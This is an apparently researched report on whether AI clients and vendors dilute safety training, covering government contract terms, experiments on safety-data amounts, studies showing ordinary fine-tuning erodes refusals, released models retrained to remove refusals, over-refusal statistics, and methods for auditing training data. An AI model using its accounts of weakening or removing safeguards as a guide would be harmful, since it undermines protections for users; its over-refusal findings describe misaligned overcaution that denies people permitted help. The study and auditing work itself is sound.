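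GSA probably retreated because of industry criticism. The March draft drew immediate complaints about its scope, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence, and GSA received over 75 comments during the summer. In March, Pullin and colleagues had described the ban on refusals as a practical problem for contractors. Many contractors resell or build on another company's model, and the draft made them responsible for that company's compliance. A reseller could have been in breach because of a filter it didn't control. This objection is commercial and has little to do with whether the refusals were good ones. GSA has said it doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so we can't tell which complaint led to them.

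The Defense Department got terms from several suppliers that GSA gave up seeking from the industry. One reason may be that the department negotiated with companies separately, while GSA published a single text that suppliers could criticize together and in public. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, a stronger position than that of the locked-in buyer in Hart and colleagues' model. The department's need was also more urgent, with a war against Iran beginning the day after Anthropic's deadline. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

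GSA's concession is also limited, because the September clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. An agency that is tired of refusals can now stop using the model, which gives a supplier that wants to keep the business a reason to reduce them. The clause still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements where the two conflict, according to a legal comparison on Mondaq (2026). This matters less now that the clause no longer forbids refusals, but it would matter again if GSA restored the ban. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

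## What experiments and tests of fine-tuned models show

A supplier that wants to keep a client like GSA could train its next model to refuse less. To find out how much such a change matters, researchers have trained copies of one model on different safety data, and have tested models before and after fine-tuning for other work. These experiments show how training data affects behaviour, but they involve no client requests, so they can't show whether such requests lead suppliers to train models to refuse less.

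### How much safety data a model needs

When Meta trained its chatbot Llama 2, adding safety data raised the average safety score and gradually got rid of the most unsafe answers, with little effect on helpfulness. *Llama 2* (2023) also reports that false refusals became more common, but only rose to about 0.05% on ordinary prompts with all the safety data included. They were much more common on borderline prompts, such as harmless requests that contain the word "bomb".

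In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 13 billion weights and no safety training, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, one of the models gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding 100 examples made the answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 (roughly 2.5% to 5% of the total) reduced the harm substantially. Scores on tests of general ability didn't fall. With 2,000 examples, however, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

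A newer experiment suggests that the wording of the refusals matters more than their number. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. They wrote the safe answers in three ways: a bare refusal, an explanation of the danger without any refusal, or both. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Safe answers in training | Harmful requests answered, 256 → 2,048 examples | Harmless but alarming requests answered, 256 → 2,048 examples |
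|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3% → 1% | 46% → 18% |
| Refusal and explanation | 2% → 0% | 40% → 34% |
| Explanation only | 2% → 2% | 65% → 66% |

Eight times as much data made almost no difference to harmful answers in the table, because 256 examples had already nearly eliminated them. But the table covers only blunt harmful requests. On four harder tests, which include tricks for getting past refusals, models trained on 256 examples still gave many harmful answers. Mistral-7B did so 27% of the time after training on bare refusals and 16% after training on refusals with explanations. A bare refusal is quicker to write, so a vendor paid per example has a reason to leave out the explanation, even though explanations seem to make the model harder to trick.

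Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, kept the safety examples constant and varied the amount of general data. Their small Brazilian model has 1.7 billion weights and refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests before safety training. They trained it on 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to legitimate requests, plus enough general data to make up between 10% and 60% of the mix. As the share of general data rose, refusals fell from about three quarters of the training set to about a third.

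The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts when general data made up 30% of the mix or less, and 14 or 15 of them above that. Its false refusals fell from 11 of 34 harmless prompts at 10% general data to 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. Menezes and colleagues recommend about 40%, where the model refused 15 harmful prompts and 3 harmless ones, but they warn that they trained only one model at each setting. The two-prompt rise at 60% could easily be chance, while the earlier fall is large enough to take more seriously.

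Together, these experiments suggest that the effect is steep at first and then flattens out, with no sharp threshold that applies to every model. The amount of safety data needed depends on the model's size, among other things. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its 8-billion-weight models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-weight models to become comparably safe. A client that switches to a smaller, cheaper model without changing its safety order could therefore end up with a less safe product.

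The flat part of the curve makes moderate cuts hard to detect. If the invented hospital halved its order from 10,000 safety examples to 5,000, safety examples would still make up about 2.5% of the training set, near the bottom of the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues. The hospital's model would also start with its original developer's safety training, while theirs had none. A test of blunt harmful requests might well show no change. Cutting the order to 50 examples would be riskier, but the result would still depend on what the developer had already taught the model.

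The number of training examples is also a poor measure of safety if the training method doesn't work. Menezes and colleagues first trained an earlier generation of their model on preference data, before switching to example answers. The model came to favour the safe answer in almost every training pair, but when it had to write its own answers, it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. A vendor could show a client those near-perfect training statistics in good faith without having made the model any safer.

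### When one category is missing

The hospital also dropped domestic violence examples from its order and replaced them with examples from other categories. Whether this works depends on how far safety behaviour carries over from one subject to another.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this in models that handle both images and text. The models are asked to point out things in pictures, and some requests are harmful or rely on prejudice. A model trained only on direct harm refused 73.4% of the biased requests in one test. A model trained only on bias refused 78.5% of the directly harmful requests in one test but only 25.6% in another. Training on one category therefore gives some protection against another, but the amount is hard to predict.

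Safety training can carry over even less between formats. In the same experiments, teaching a model to refuse harmful questions about a picture did almost nothing to stop it from pointing out harmful things in the picture. Bianchi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with text. Models that learned from questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models that learned from instructions. A specification that lists the right subjects can still leave a gap if every example has the same form.

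There is less evidence on whether dropping a category harms the remaining ones. The image experiments suggest that each kind of training supports the other, so removing one might slightly weaken the rest, but they don't test this for a broad set of text examples like the hospital's. A test on such a set would have to report each category separately, because a good average can hide one bad result. Yuan and colleagues reported results by group for OpenAI's newer training method and found that safety held steady or improved in all four groups: illicit activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information.

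Dropping a category from safety training can cause over-refusal as well as unsafe answers, so even perfect carry-over of refusals from other subjects would not be enough for domestic violence. The hospital's model may learn from those subjects to refuse to help someone track a partner who has left. It should also help a frightened person plan how to leave, and refusals don't teach that. An early version of the Brazilian model wrongly turned away people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Its makers increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating the ones about crises, and false refusals fell from 8 of 34 test prompts to 4. The model also refused one more of the 16 harmful prompts.

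### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

A client can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour without changing the safety data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots that had already had safety training, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, on widely used datasets of ordinary instructions. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training them to follow instructions conflicted with it.

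In every case shown, fine-tuning weakened safety more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than in other categories. One possible reason is that the original developers had supplied less safety data on those subjects. If so, gaps in the safety training ordered earlier might become visible only after a later client fine-tunes the model.

Mixing safety examples into the ordinary data helped, but only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. Even the best result reversed less than half of the increase, and going from 500 to 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

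Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, repeated this kind of test on three newer models. They fine-tuned each model separately for seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions, translation and programming. In some runs they added one safety example for every hundred task examples, drawn from one of two public safety datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

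| Model | Task data only | With 1% random Aegis | With 1% random BeaverTails | With 1% selected BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% |

Even before fine-tuning, Mistral gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one of the three sets. Surprisingly, adding a random sample of BeaverTails made every model less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor examples in the dataset. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned to answer medical exam questions, the BeaverTails sample raised its rate of unsafe answers from 14.9% to 78.4%, while the Aegis sample lowered it to 3.3%. Its exam score stayed at about 62% in all three cases, so a hospital that checked only the medical answers would not have detected the change in safety.

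The table's last column shows a repair that chooses safety examples according to what the particular model lacks. Each example pairs a harmful request x with a safe answer. The method first has the model write its own answer to x, then computes

$$\text{score} = R(x, \text{safe answer}) - R(x, \text{model's own answer})$$

R is high when the model's internal state resembles its usual state for refusals, and low when it resembles the state for harmful compliance. Suppose the safe answer has R = 0.6. If the model's own answer is already a refusal with R = 0.55, the example scores 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the model would learn little from it. If its own answer is harmful, with R = −0.3, the example scores 0.9 and ranks near the top. With examples selected this way from Aegis, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, though Mistral stayed at about 30%. The method needs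 access to the client's model, so a vendor that sells every client the same package of examples can't use it.

In the experiments with mathematics data, safer models generally also refused harmless requests more often. A client that asks for a repair might therefore complain about over-refusal afterwards.

Other repairs leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and add a correction when it runs. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that one such tool, trained on 18 kinds of task, reduced harmful answers from a fine-tuned Llama 3 to 0.05%. When general instruction-following tasks were left out of the tool's training, the figure rose to 4.88%. Leaving out mathematics and programming, or conversation, made hardly any difference. A deployer would therefore want to know whether the tool's training covered tasks similar to the deployer's own.

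These repairs are promising, but most of the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The only commercial model that researchers fine-tuned in these studies is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023. The results show that fine-tuning often erodes safety, sometimes severely, but they are a poor guide to how much safety one of this year's leading models would lose if a hospital fine-tuned it through the developer's own service.

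### Models that people have already released

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Released models reflect what people actually do, unlike laboratory experiments, which use settings that researchers choose. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 models that other people had derived from four popular small ones. A keyword search for terms about training and safety cut these to 1,298. An AI system then graded how well each model's description documented its task, method, data and safety measures. Han and Takahashi picked a varied group by hand from the best-documented models, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe.

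The main comparison covers eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. Fifteen public tests score each model out of 100 for safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. Compared with the official versions, the Llama group lost 4.9 points of safety on average, while the Qwen group gained 0.7. The Qwen group's main problem was over-refusal, since its score for answering harmless requests fell by 20.1 points.

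The Llama average probably overstates erosion. One of the eight models is the raw Llama model from before Meta trained it to act as an assistant, and it scores 17.5 points below the official version. Two others score 14.2 and about 3 points below it. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, their weights differ from the official version's by 18.3%, the same as the raw model's. This suggests that their makers started from the raw model and that these two models never had the official version's safety training. Without these three models, the average loss is 0.9 points.

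A model's description may tell a buyer little about how safe the model is. The maker of the model that lost 14.2 points had trained it on a content-safety dataset from NVIDIA and said so, but the model was one of the least safe in the group.

The results don't show which training methods are riskiest. Here are six of the models, with the change in points from the official version:

| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Method | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
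|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) | Example answers | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Assessing cyber threats (Llama) | Example answers | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Removing refusals (Llama) | Direct edit of the weights | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Following harmful examples (Qwen) | Example answers | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Programming (Qwen) | Example answers, through a small add-on to the model | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Using software tools (Qwen) | Reinforcement learning | +18.5 | −29.7 |

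Reinforcement learning looks safest and the add-on looks worst, but the methods were used for different purposes and with different data, and most are represented by only one or two models. The tool-using model's gain in safety also seems to come largely from refusing nearly all kinds of requests more often. Its description mentions penalties related to refusals but doesn't make clear what the training penalised.

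It is also strange that a model whose maker set out to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, while one for programmers lost 13.5. This may be partly because the official Llama model scored only 55.8 for safety and had less to lose. Three AI judges labelled each answer, and all three gave the same label to only 22.4% of them. The measurements are so noisy that differences of two or three points between individual models mean very little.

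Han and Takahashi say that their averages describe the models they chose, not public models in general. They favoured well-documented models, which probably under-represents careless developers, but they also included deliberately unsafe models, which pushes the average the other way. A more important limitation for studying client preferences is that people shared these models freely, while the models that vendors build for paying clients mostly stay private. Public pages also don't show what a client asked for.

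Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the derivatives. They measured how the official model's internal state differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and used the difference to adjust every derivative's weights. On the small Llama models, this raised the safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official version's 55.8, and lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 2.1 points. On versions of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points but the score for harmless requests fell by 7.6. A client could reasonably reject that tradeoff, particularly if it had originally complained about over-refusal.

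### When a company retrains a model to suit itself

In a few cases an outside company has openly changed what a model refuses. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. That April Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, retrained to answer the same kinds of question and to produce less harmful content. Both companies published tests in which their versions answered many more of the censored questions than the original and kept its ability to reason.

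This was dilution by DeepSeek's own rules, but it corrected over-refusal if a model should explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Microsoft's version is also a real case of a company wanting fewer refusals on one subject and stricter behaviour on another.

Han and Takahashi's study includes a similar model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B that a firm called Lazarus AI retrained to change its politics and advertised as refusing less often. Averaged over all four scores, it did 0.3 points better than the official version. The retraining clearly didn't ruin the model, but gains elsewhere could have offset a loss of safety in that average.

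The Perplexity and Microsoft models are the clearest public cases of a company's preference changing what a model refuses. But each company decided what it wanted, did the training and chose the tests itself. Neither was a client asking a vendor for less safety training, and a vendor with a reputation to protect might have refused or done only part of the work. Companies also have much more reason to publicise the removal of Chinese censorship than to announce that they cut the training on self-harm to save money.

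### The missing experiment

A fine-tuned model that is less safe than the original is weak evidence that a client asked for less safety. Ordinary training on medical questions can weaken refusals by accident. A vendor can also start from the wrong version of a model, or add safety data that makes it worse. In one experiment, a medical model gave unsafe answers 78% of the time after training that included added safety examples. An investigator who saw only that result might suspect that somebody had stripped out the model's safeguards.

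An experiment could separate these causes by giving one vendor many orders that differ only in what the client says it wants. Each order would specify the same base model, medical task, budget and deadline. Researchers would randomly assign each order one of two messages. One would only describe the task, and the other would add that the hospital's staff find the current model too cautious and want fewer refusals. Testers who didn't know which message went with which order would give every finished model the same harmful and harmless prompts.

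Suppose the base model answers 5% of the harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, the models from neutral orders answer 15% on average, and those from orders with the complaint answer 22%. The neutral orders show that 10 points of the increase come from fine-tuning and whatever else the vendor normally does. The remaining 7 points are the effect of the request:

$$\text{effect of the request} = (22 - 5) - (15 - 5) = 7$$

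If the vendor's models also answered many more of the harmless prompts, the change would partly correct over-refusal. If they answered no more of them than before, the client would have given up safety without getting more helpful models in return.

The number of orders matters because two models trained the same way can behave differently. If results typically varied by 8 points from one order to the next, the researchers would need about 21 orders with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect at the usual significance level. The scan of the Brazilian model had only one training run at each setting.

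Varying the price as well would help researchers distinguish reductions the client requested from a vendor's failure to deliver what was ordered. Half the orders with each message could offer, say, 30% less money for the same specification. If the safety examples in the cheaper orders had fewer explanations or more near-copies, the vendor would have cut quality without being asked. To check this, the researchers would need the training data and the vendor's working guidelines as well as the finished models.

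The hard part would be keeping the experiment secret, since a vendor that knows it is being studied will probably behave better than usual. The orders would have to look real, and the researchers would need to pay for them in full, keep the resulting models away from the public, and perhaps get the vendor's general consent months in advance. Large AI developers could do this more easily because they already place many orders with the same vendors and could vary the wording of real ones. The experiment would measure how vendors respond when clients ask for fewer refusals, but finding out how often clients ask would still require access to their correspondence with vendors.

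## Auditing the instructions, the data and the process

An auditor who can read the correspondence between a client and its vendor can find out what the client asked for without running a secret experiment. With the vendor's other records, the auditor can also find out which rules the raters worked from, what they produced and how much of it reached the model. Researchers have developed methods for most of these steps, but have tested them separately and mostly on public datasets or small models.

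### Following an order through the records

The auditor starts with the client's specification and every dated version of the guidelines, and lists what changed from each version to the next. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss a rule that a vendor loosened in March and restored in October, though the data would still contain seven months of examples written under the looser rule. TransPerfect's 70 updates in a year show how often guidelines can change. The auditor then looks for the message that requested each change, and also reads messages rejecting batches, since clients sometimes enforce rules they never wrote down.

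An audit is easier if the records are in a standard form from the beginning. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) proposes 25 questions for anyone who commissions labelled data. They cover the precise instructions, how annotators are chosen and paid, how quality is defined, patterns of disagreement and plans for later updates. But none asks for earlier versions of the instructions or the name of whoever requested a change, so a client that wants to detect dilution should add both. The answers are also self-reported, so the auditor has to check them against the original documents.

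Next, the auditor counts how many delivered examples teach each rule. For the invented hospital, the count would show that the order no longer included any examples about domestic violence, even though the total was still 10,000. A strict rule with no examples probably does very little. Near-copies should count only once, because otherwise 2,000 rewordings of 50 prompts would pass as full coverage.

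Specialists can re-rate a random sample of answers to distinguish poor work from poor guidelines. They can also check whether a rule changed by judging each answer under both the old and the new guidelines, without seeing the original verdicts or knowing which version came first. If an approved answer fails under the old rule and passes under the new one, the rule has become looser.

Payment records help separate the client's decisions from the vendor's. If the client paid for six minutes of review per example and the vendor paid its raters for three, the vendor kept the difference. Rejection records show which rules reviewers enforced in practice. If reviewers kept rejecting cautious answers that the guidelines allowed, raters will have learned to approve less cautious ones.

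The auditor should also trace what happened to rejected work. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers said they had had work rejected or had not been paid for it, and note that some platforms let the client keep rejected work. Examples that failed review may therefore still be in the training set.

Interviews with raters can fill gaps in the records, but secrecy rules limit what raters can say. Dias reports that workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that many projects are identified by a nickname, without naming the client. Under Appen's terms, workers must not discuss confidential information in outside groups. An audit clause should release raters from these promises when they talk to the auditor.

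### How many examples to check

Suppose that 2% of the delivered examples break the specification. Each random pick has a 98% chance of missing them, so the auditor needs enough picks, n, to make it unlikely that all of them miss:

$$1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

If 2% of examples are bad, a sample of 149 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The size of the delivery hardly matters, so 149 would do for 10,000 examples or a million. Rarer faults need larger samples: 299 if 1% of examples are bad, and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

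Sampling each category separately is usually worthwhile. Suppose the only bad examples in the hospital's original order are 2% of the 2,000 in the self-harm category, or 40 of the 10,000 delivered. A sample of 149 from the whole delivery has only a 45% chance of including one. Drawing 149 from each of the five categories, 745 in all, raises the chance to 95%. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes about 75 hours, compared with the 1,000 hours of review that the hospital first ordered. If specialists recognise only 80% of bad examples, each sample has to grow from 149 to 186 to give the same chance of finding one.

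One bad example doesn't establish a breach, because the contract may allow some errors. Three bad examples in a sample of 149 would suggest an error rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. An auditor who finds none in a sample of that size can conclude only that the rate is probably below 2%.

### Categories that nobody ordered

All of these checks compare the vendor's work with what the client wrote. If the hospital had never thought of domestic violence, its specification, guidelines and examples would agree with one another and the audit would find nothing wrong. The auditor therefore needs a standard that the client didn't write, and should choose it before opening the records so that nobody can fit it to the results.

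OpenAI's public *Model Spec* might be enough for a general chatbot. For a hospital, a list of situations that clinicians have drawn from patients' calls and complaints would probably be better. A missing category isn't necessarily a fault, but the hospital should be able to explain why it's missing. The original developer may have covered it well, or the hospital may send such questions to a nurse.

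The data can also have gaps within a category that the client did order. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from the ones its raters express. If every pair of answers about domestic violence consists of two refusals, the raters' choices can't teach the model when to help, however many pairs the vendor delivers.

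The way a vendor generates the answers matters as much as its instructions to raters. In two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, people received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. In the other, the answers came from a single model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differed in what they recommended.

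### Inferring the rules from the ratings

If guidelines are missing, or the auditor doubts that raters followed them, the ratings themselves are evidence of the rules. Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, search for a short list of written principles, c, from which a language model can reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(\text{raters' choices},\ \text{model's choices given } c\big), \qquad |c| \le n$$

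*Inverse Constitutional AI* has a language model propose principles that might explain the choices, groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well the remaining principles predict the choices, discards the poor predictors and keeps at most n, so that the list is short enough to read. An auditor could compare the final list with the official guidelines and ask about any principle that appears in only one of them.

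The method of Movva and colleagues starts from the differences between the two answers in each pair. A small neural network looks for up to 32 recurring differences, such as "refuses the request" or "uses headings", of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each one in words, and another checks the description against further pairs. A regression then estimates how each difference affects the raters' choices:

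$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z is how much more of the feature the first answer has than the second, ℓ is how much longer it is, and σ turns the sum into a probability. A negative β means that raters disliked the feature, after allowing for any preference for longer answers.

In votes from LMArena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs that showed this most strongly, Movva and colleagues found that the losing answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the winner was often unsafe. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

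The LMArena result shows that an auditor can detect a strong preference against refusals without seeing any instructions. It isn't an example of dilution, because LMArena's voters weren't following anyone's safety guidelines. Movva and colleagues report that *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed this preference, though they were comparing it with their own competing method.

A reward model trained on the LMArena votes chose the safe answer on 8.9% of a test's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing the 1,000 votes that most strongly showed a dislike of refusals raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects.

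An auditor could use the same method to compare ratings from before and after a guideline update. For example, if GlobalLogic's raters applied the April 2025 rule on repeating users' words, the penalty for repeated slurs should have shrunk that month. The method is better at finding broad habits than narrow rules. Its features captured about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance, and a rule about overdoses that affects one pair in a thousand might never show up. The auditor would also have to read the pairs to tell whether raters disliked needless refusals or refusals in general.

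### Reading a public safety dataset

Reading the examples can reveal problems that comparing them with the instructions would miss. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sampled about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of the harmlessness section of Anthropic's dataset. In each conversation, a rater had chosen the less harmful of two answers.

Only 11.8% of the preferred answers were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred because the alternative was worse.

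The raters had done what Anthropic asked, so checking their ratings against the instructions would have turned up few problems. Anthropic wanted a comparison and left harm undefined to get varied data. Some raters tried to provoke the model with questions about violent crime, while another asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

The effect of harmful preferred answers depends on how a developer uses them in training. A model trained only on the comparisons learns that one answer is less bad than another. But a common recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues used in their experiments, first trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, including the harmful ones. An auditor therefore has to ask about the training method as well as the data. The dataset dates from 2022, so these percentages are poor evidence of what vendors deliver today.

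### Proving which data entered training

Finding the right files on a developer's computer doesn't prove that the developer trained a model on them. The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost about as much as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a cheaper check, which requires the developer to commit to its data in advance.

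Before training, the developer computes a hash of every example. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text. The developer then combines the hashes into a single number, the seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

H is the hash function, each d is an example, ∘ means joining the codes, and the last term is a random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Changing one character in one example would produce an entirely different order, so the developer can't train on one dataset and later invent another that fits the same run. The developer also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

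The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints and recomputes the seed. It then tests whether each checkpoint remembers the examples the model should just have seen. The test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text:

$$M = \text{average loss on unseen texts} - \text{loss on this example}$$

If the average loss is 3.0 and the loss on the example is 2.8, M is 0.2. M should jump right after the model trains on an example, and if it doesn't, the developer may have skipped that example. The verifier can settle doubtful cases by retraining from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the results.

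Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training, not counting any retraining. In experiments on GPT-2, a small older model, the test could detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the examples in a segment. Undeclared extra examples are harder to find, because the verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. Retraining can expose them, but a modest addition to a few segments would probably go undetected. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts, so it can't check a large part of modern safety training.

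The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is better at detecting added data. Its software records a signed fingerprint of the model at every training step and replays about 1% of the steps. With this software, a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long to train. The method caught undeclared data almost every time when there was enough to influence the model, while the memory test of Choi and colleagues often missed it. The practical version works only if the developer cannot forge or tamper with a disguised recording program that runs on the developer's own machines.

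A short fine-tuning run gives the auditor fewer altered steps to catch. If replays were the only check, an auditor who replayed 1% of steps would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that altered 299 steps, but only a 10% chance if it altered 10. To have a 95% chance with 10 altered steps, the auditor would have to replay about 26% of the run, which may well be affordable for a model the size of the hospital's chatbot.

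Both methods reveal some information to the verifier, and Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to hand over its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its training while keeping the data secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural starting point, because it often changes only a small add-on to the model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that a developer computed this kind of fine-tuning correctly on the specified data.

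In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) also tie the proof to quotas for different kinds of data. A hospital could then demand proof that its 2,000 self-harm examples entered training. They report that generating the proof takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step, or roughly 7 to 13 hours for 1,500 steps. Other researchers should reproduce these figures before anyone writes the method into a contract.

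In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proving the full training process would take too much computation for large models. In their scheme, the developer commits to a finished model, and the auditor then picks texts on which the developer must prove the model's score. This prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test, but it doesn't establish which data the model learned from.

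None of these proofs shows that the data was good. A developer could prove that it trained on every harmful answer in the Anthropic dataset. A proof that quotas were met relies on the vendor's labels, so 2,000 near-copies labelled "self-harm" would satisfy it. The specialists should therefore draw their sample from the same hashed files that the proof covers, which would ensure that the examples they judge come from the data the model was trained on.

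### What companies have to disclose

An auditor without a contractual right to the records has to rely on what companies publish. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, but requires an overview of sources and not raters' guidelines. Developers must also keep more detailed documentation of how they obtained and selected their data, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation.

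A firm that modifies someone else's model can acquire these duties too, but only for its own changes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the hospital's vendor fine-tunes a model on 100 million tokens, or pieces of words, and the developer trained it on 15 trillion, the vendor uses about 0.0007% of the original computation. Most clients' fine-tuning therefore falls far below the threshold.

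California's training data law, Assembly Bill 2013, applies to much smaller changes. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in California to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. The law exempts systems built for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. This exemption probably covers models such as Claude Gov.

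Neither law requires a company to publish its instructions to raters or explain why they changed. A developer could loosen its rules on self-harm and still comply with both laws.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is a voluntary scorecard that covers more. Its 100 indicators include the instructions companies give the people who create their data, and those workers' pay, location and legal protections. However, these indicators apply only to the five largest sources of human-made data by volume, so a company could answer them completely without mentioning a safety dataset of a few thousand examples.

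Companies are also cooperating less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the scorecard's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Average scores fell partly because the 2025 edition raised the standard for several indicators. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, labour and computing. Perhaps business customers ask for this information. If so, a deployer that wants to see a supplier's guidelines may have more influence than a member of the public.

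### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access to all the records won't help much if the auditor has a reason to overlook what is in them. The best evidence for this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the private auditor who measured its pollution. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

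The researchers changed the arrangement for about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

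The conflict of interest carries over easily to AI. A vendor that picks its own auditor will prefer one that finds few problems, and so will a developer that wants to reassure its customers. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements contributed most to the result. Random assignment would also be difficult in a field with few auditors who understand safety training.

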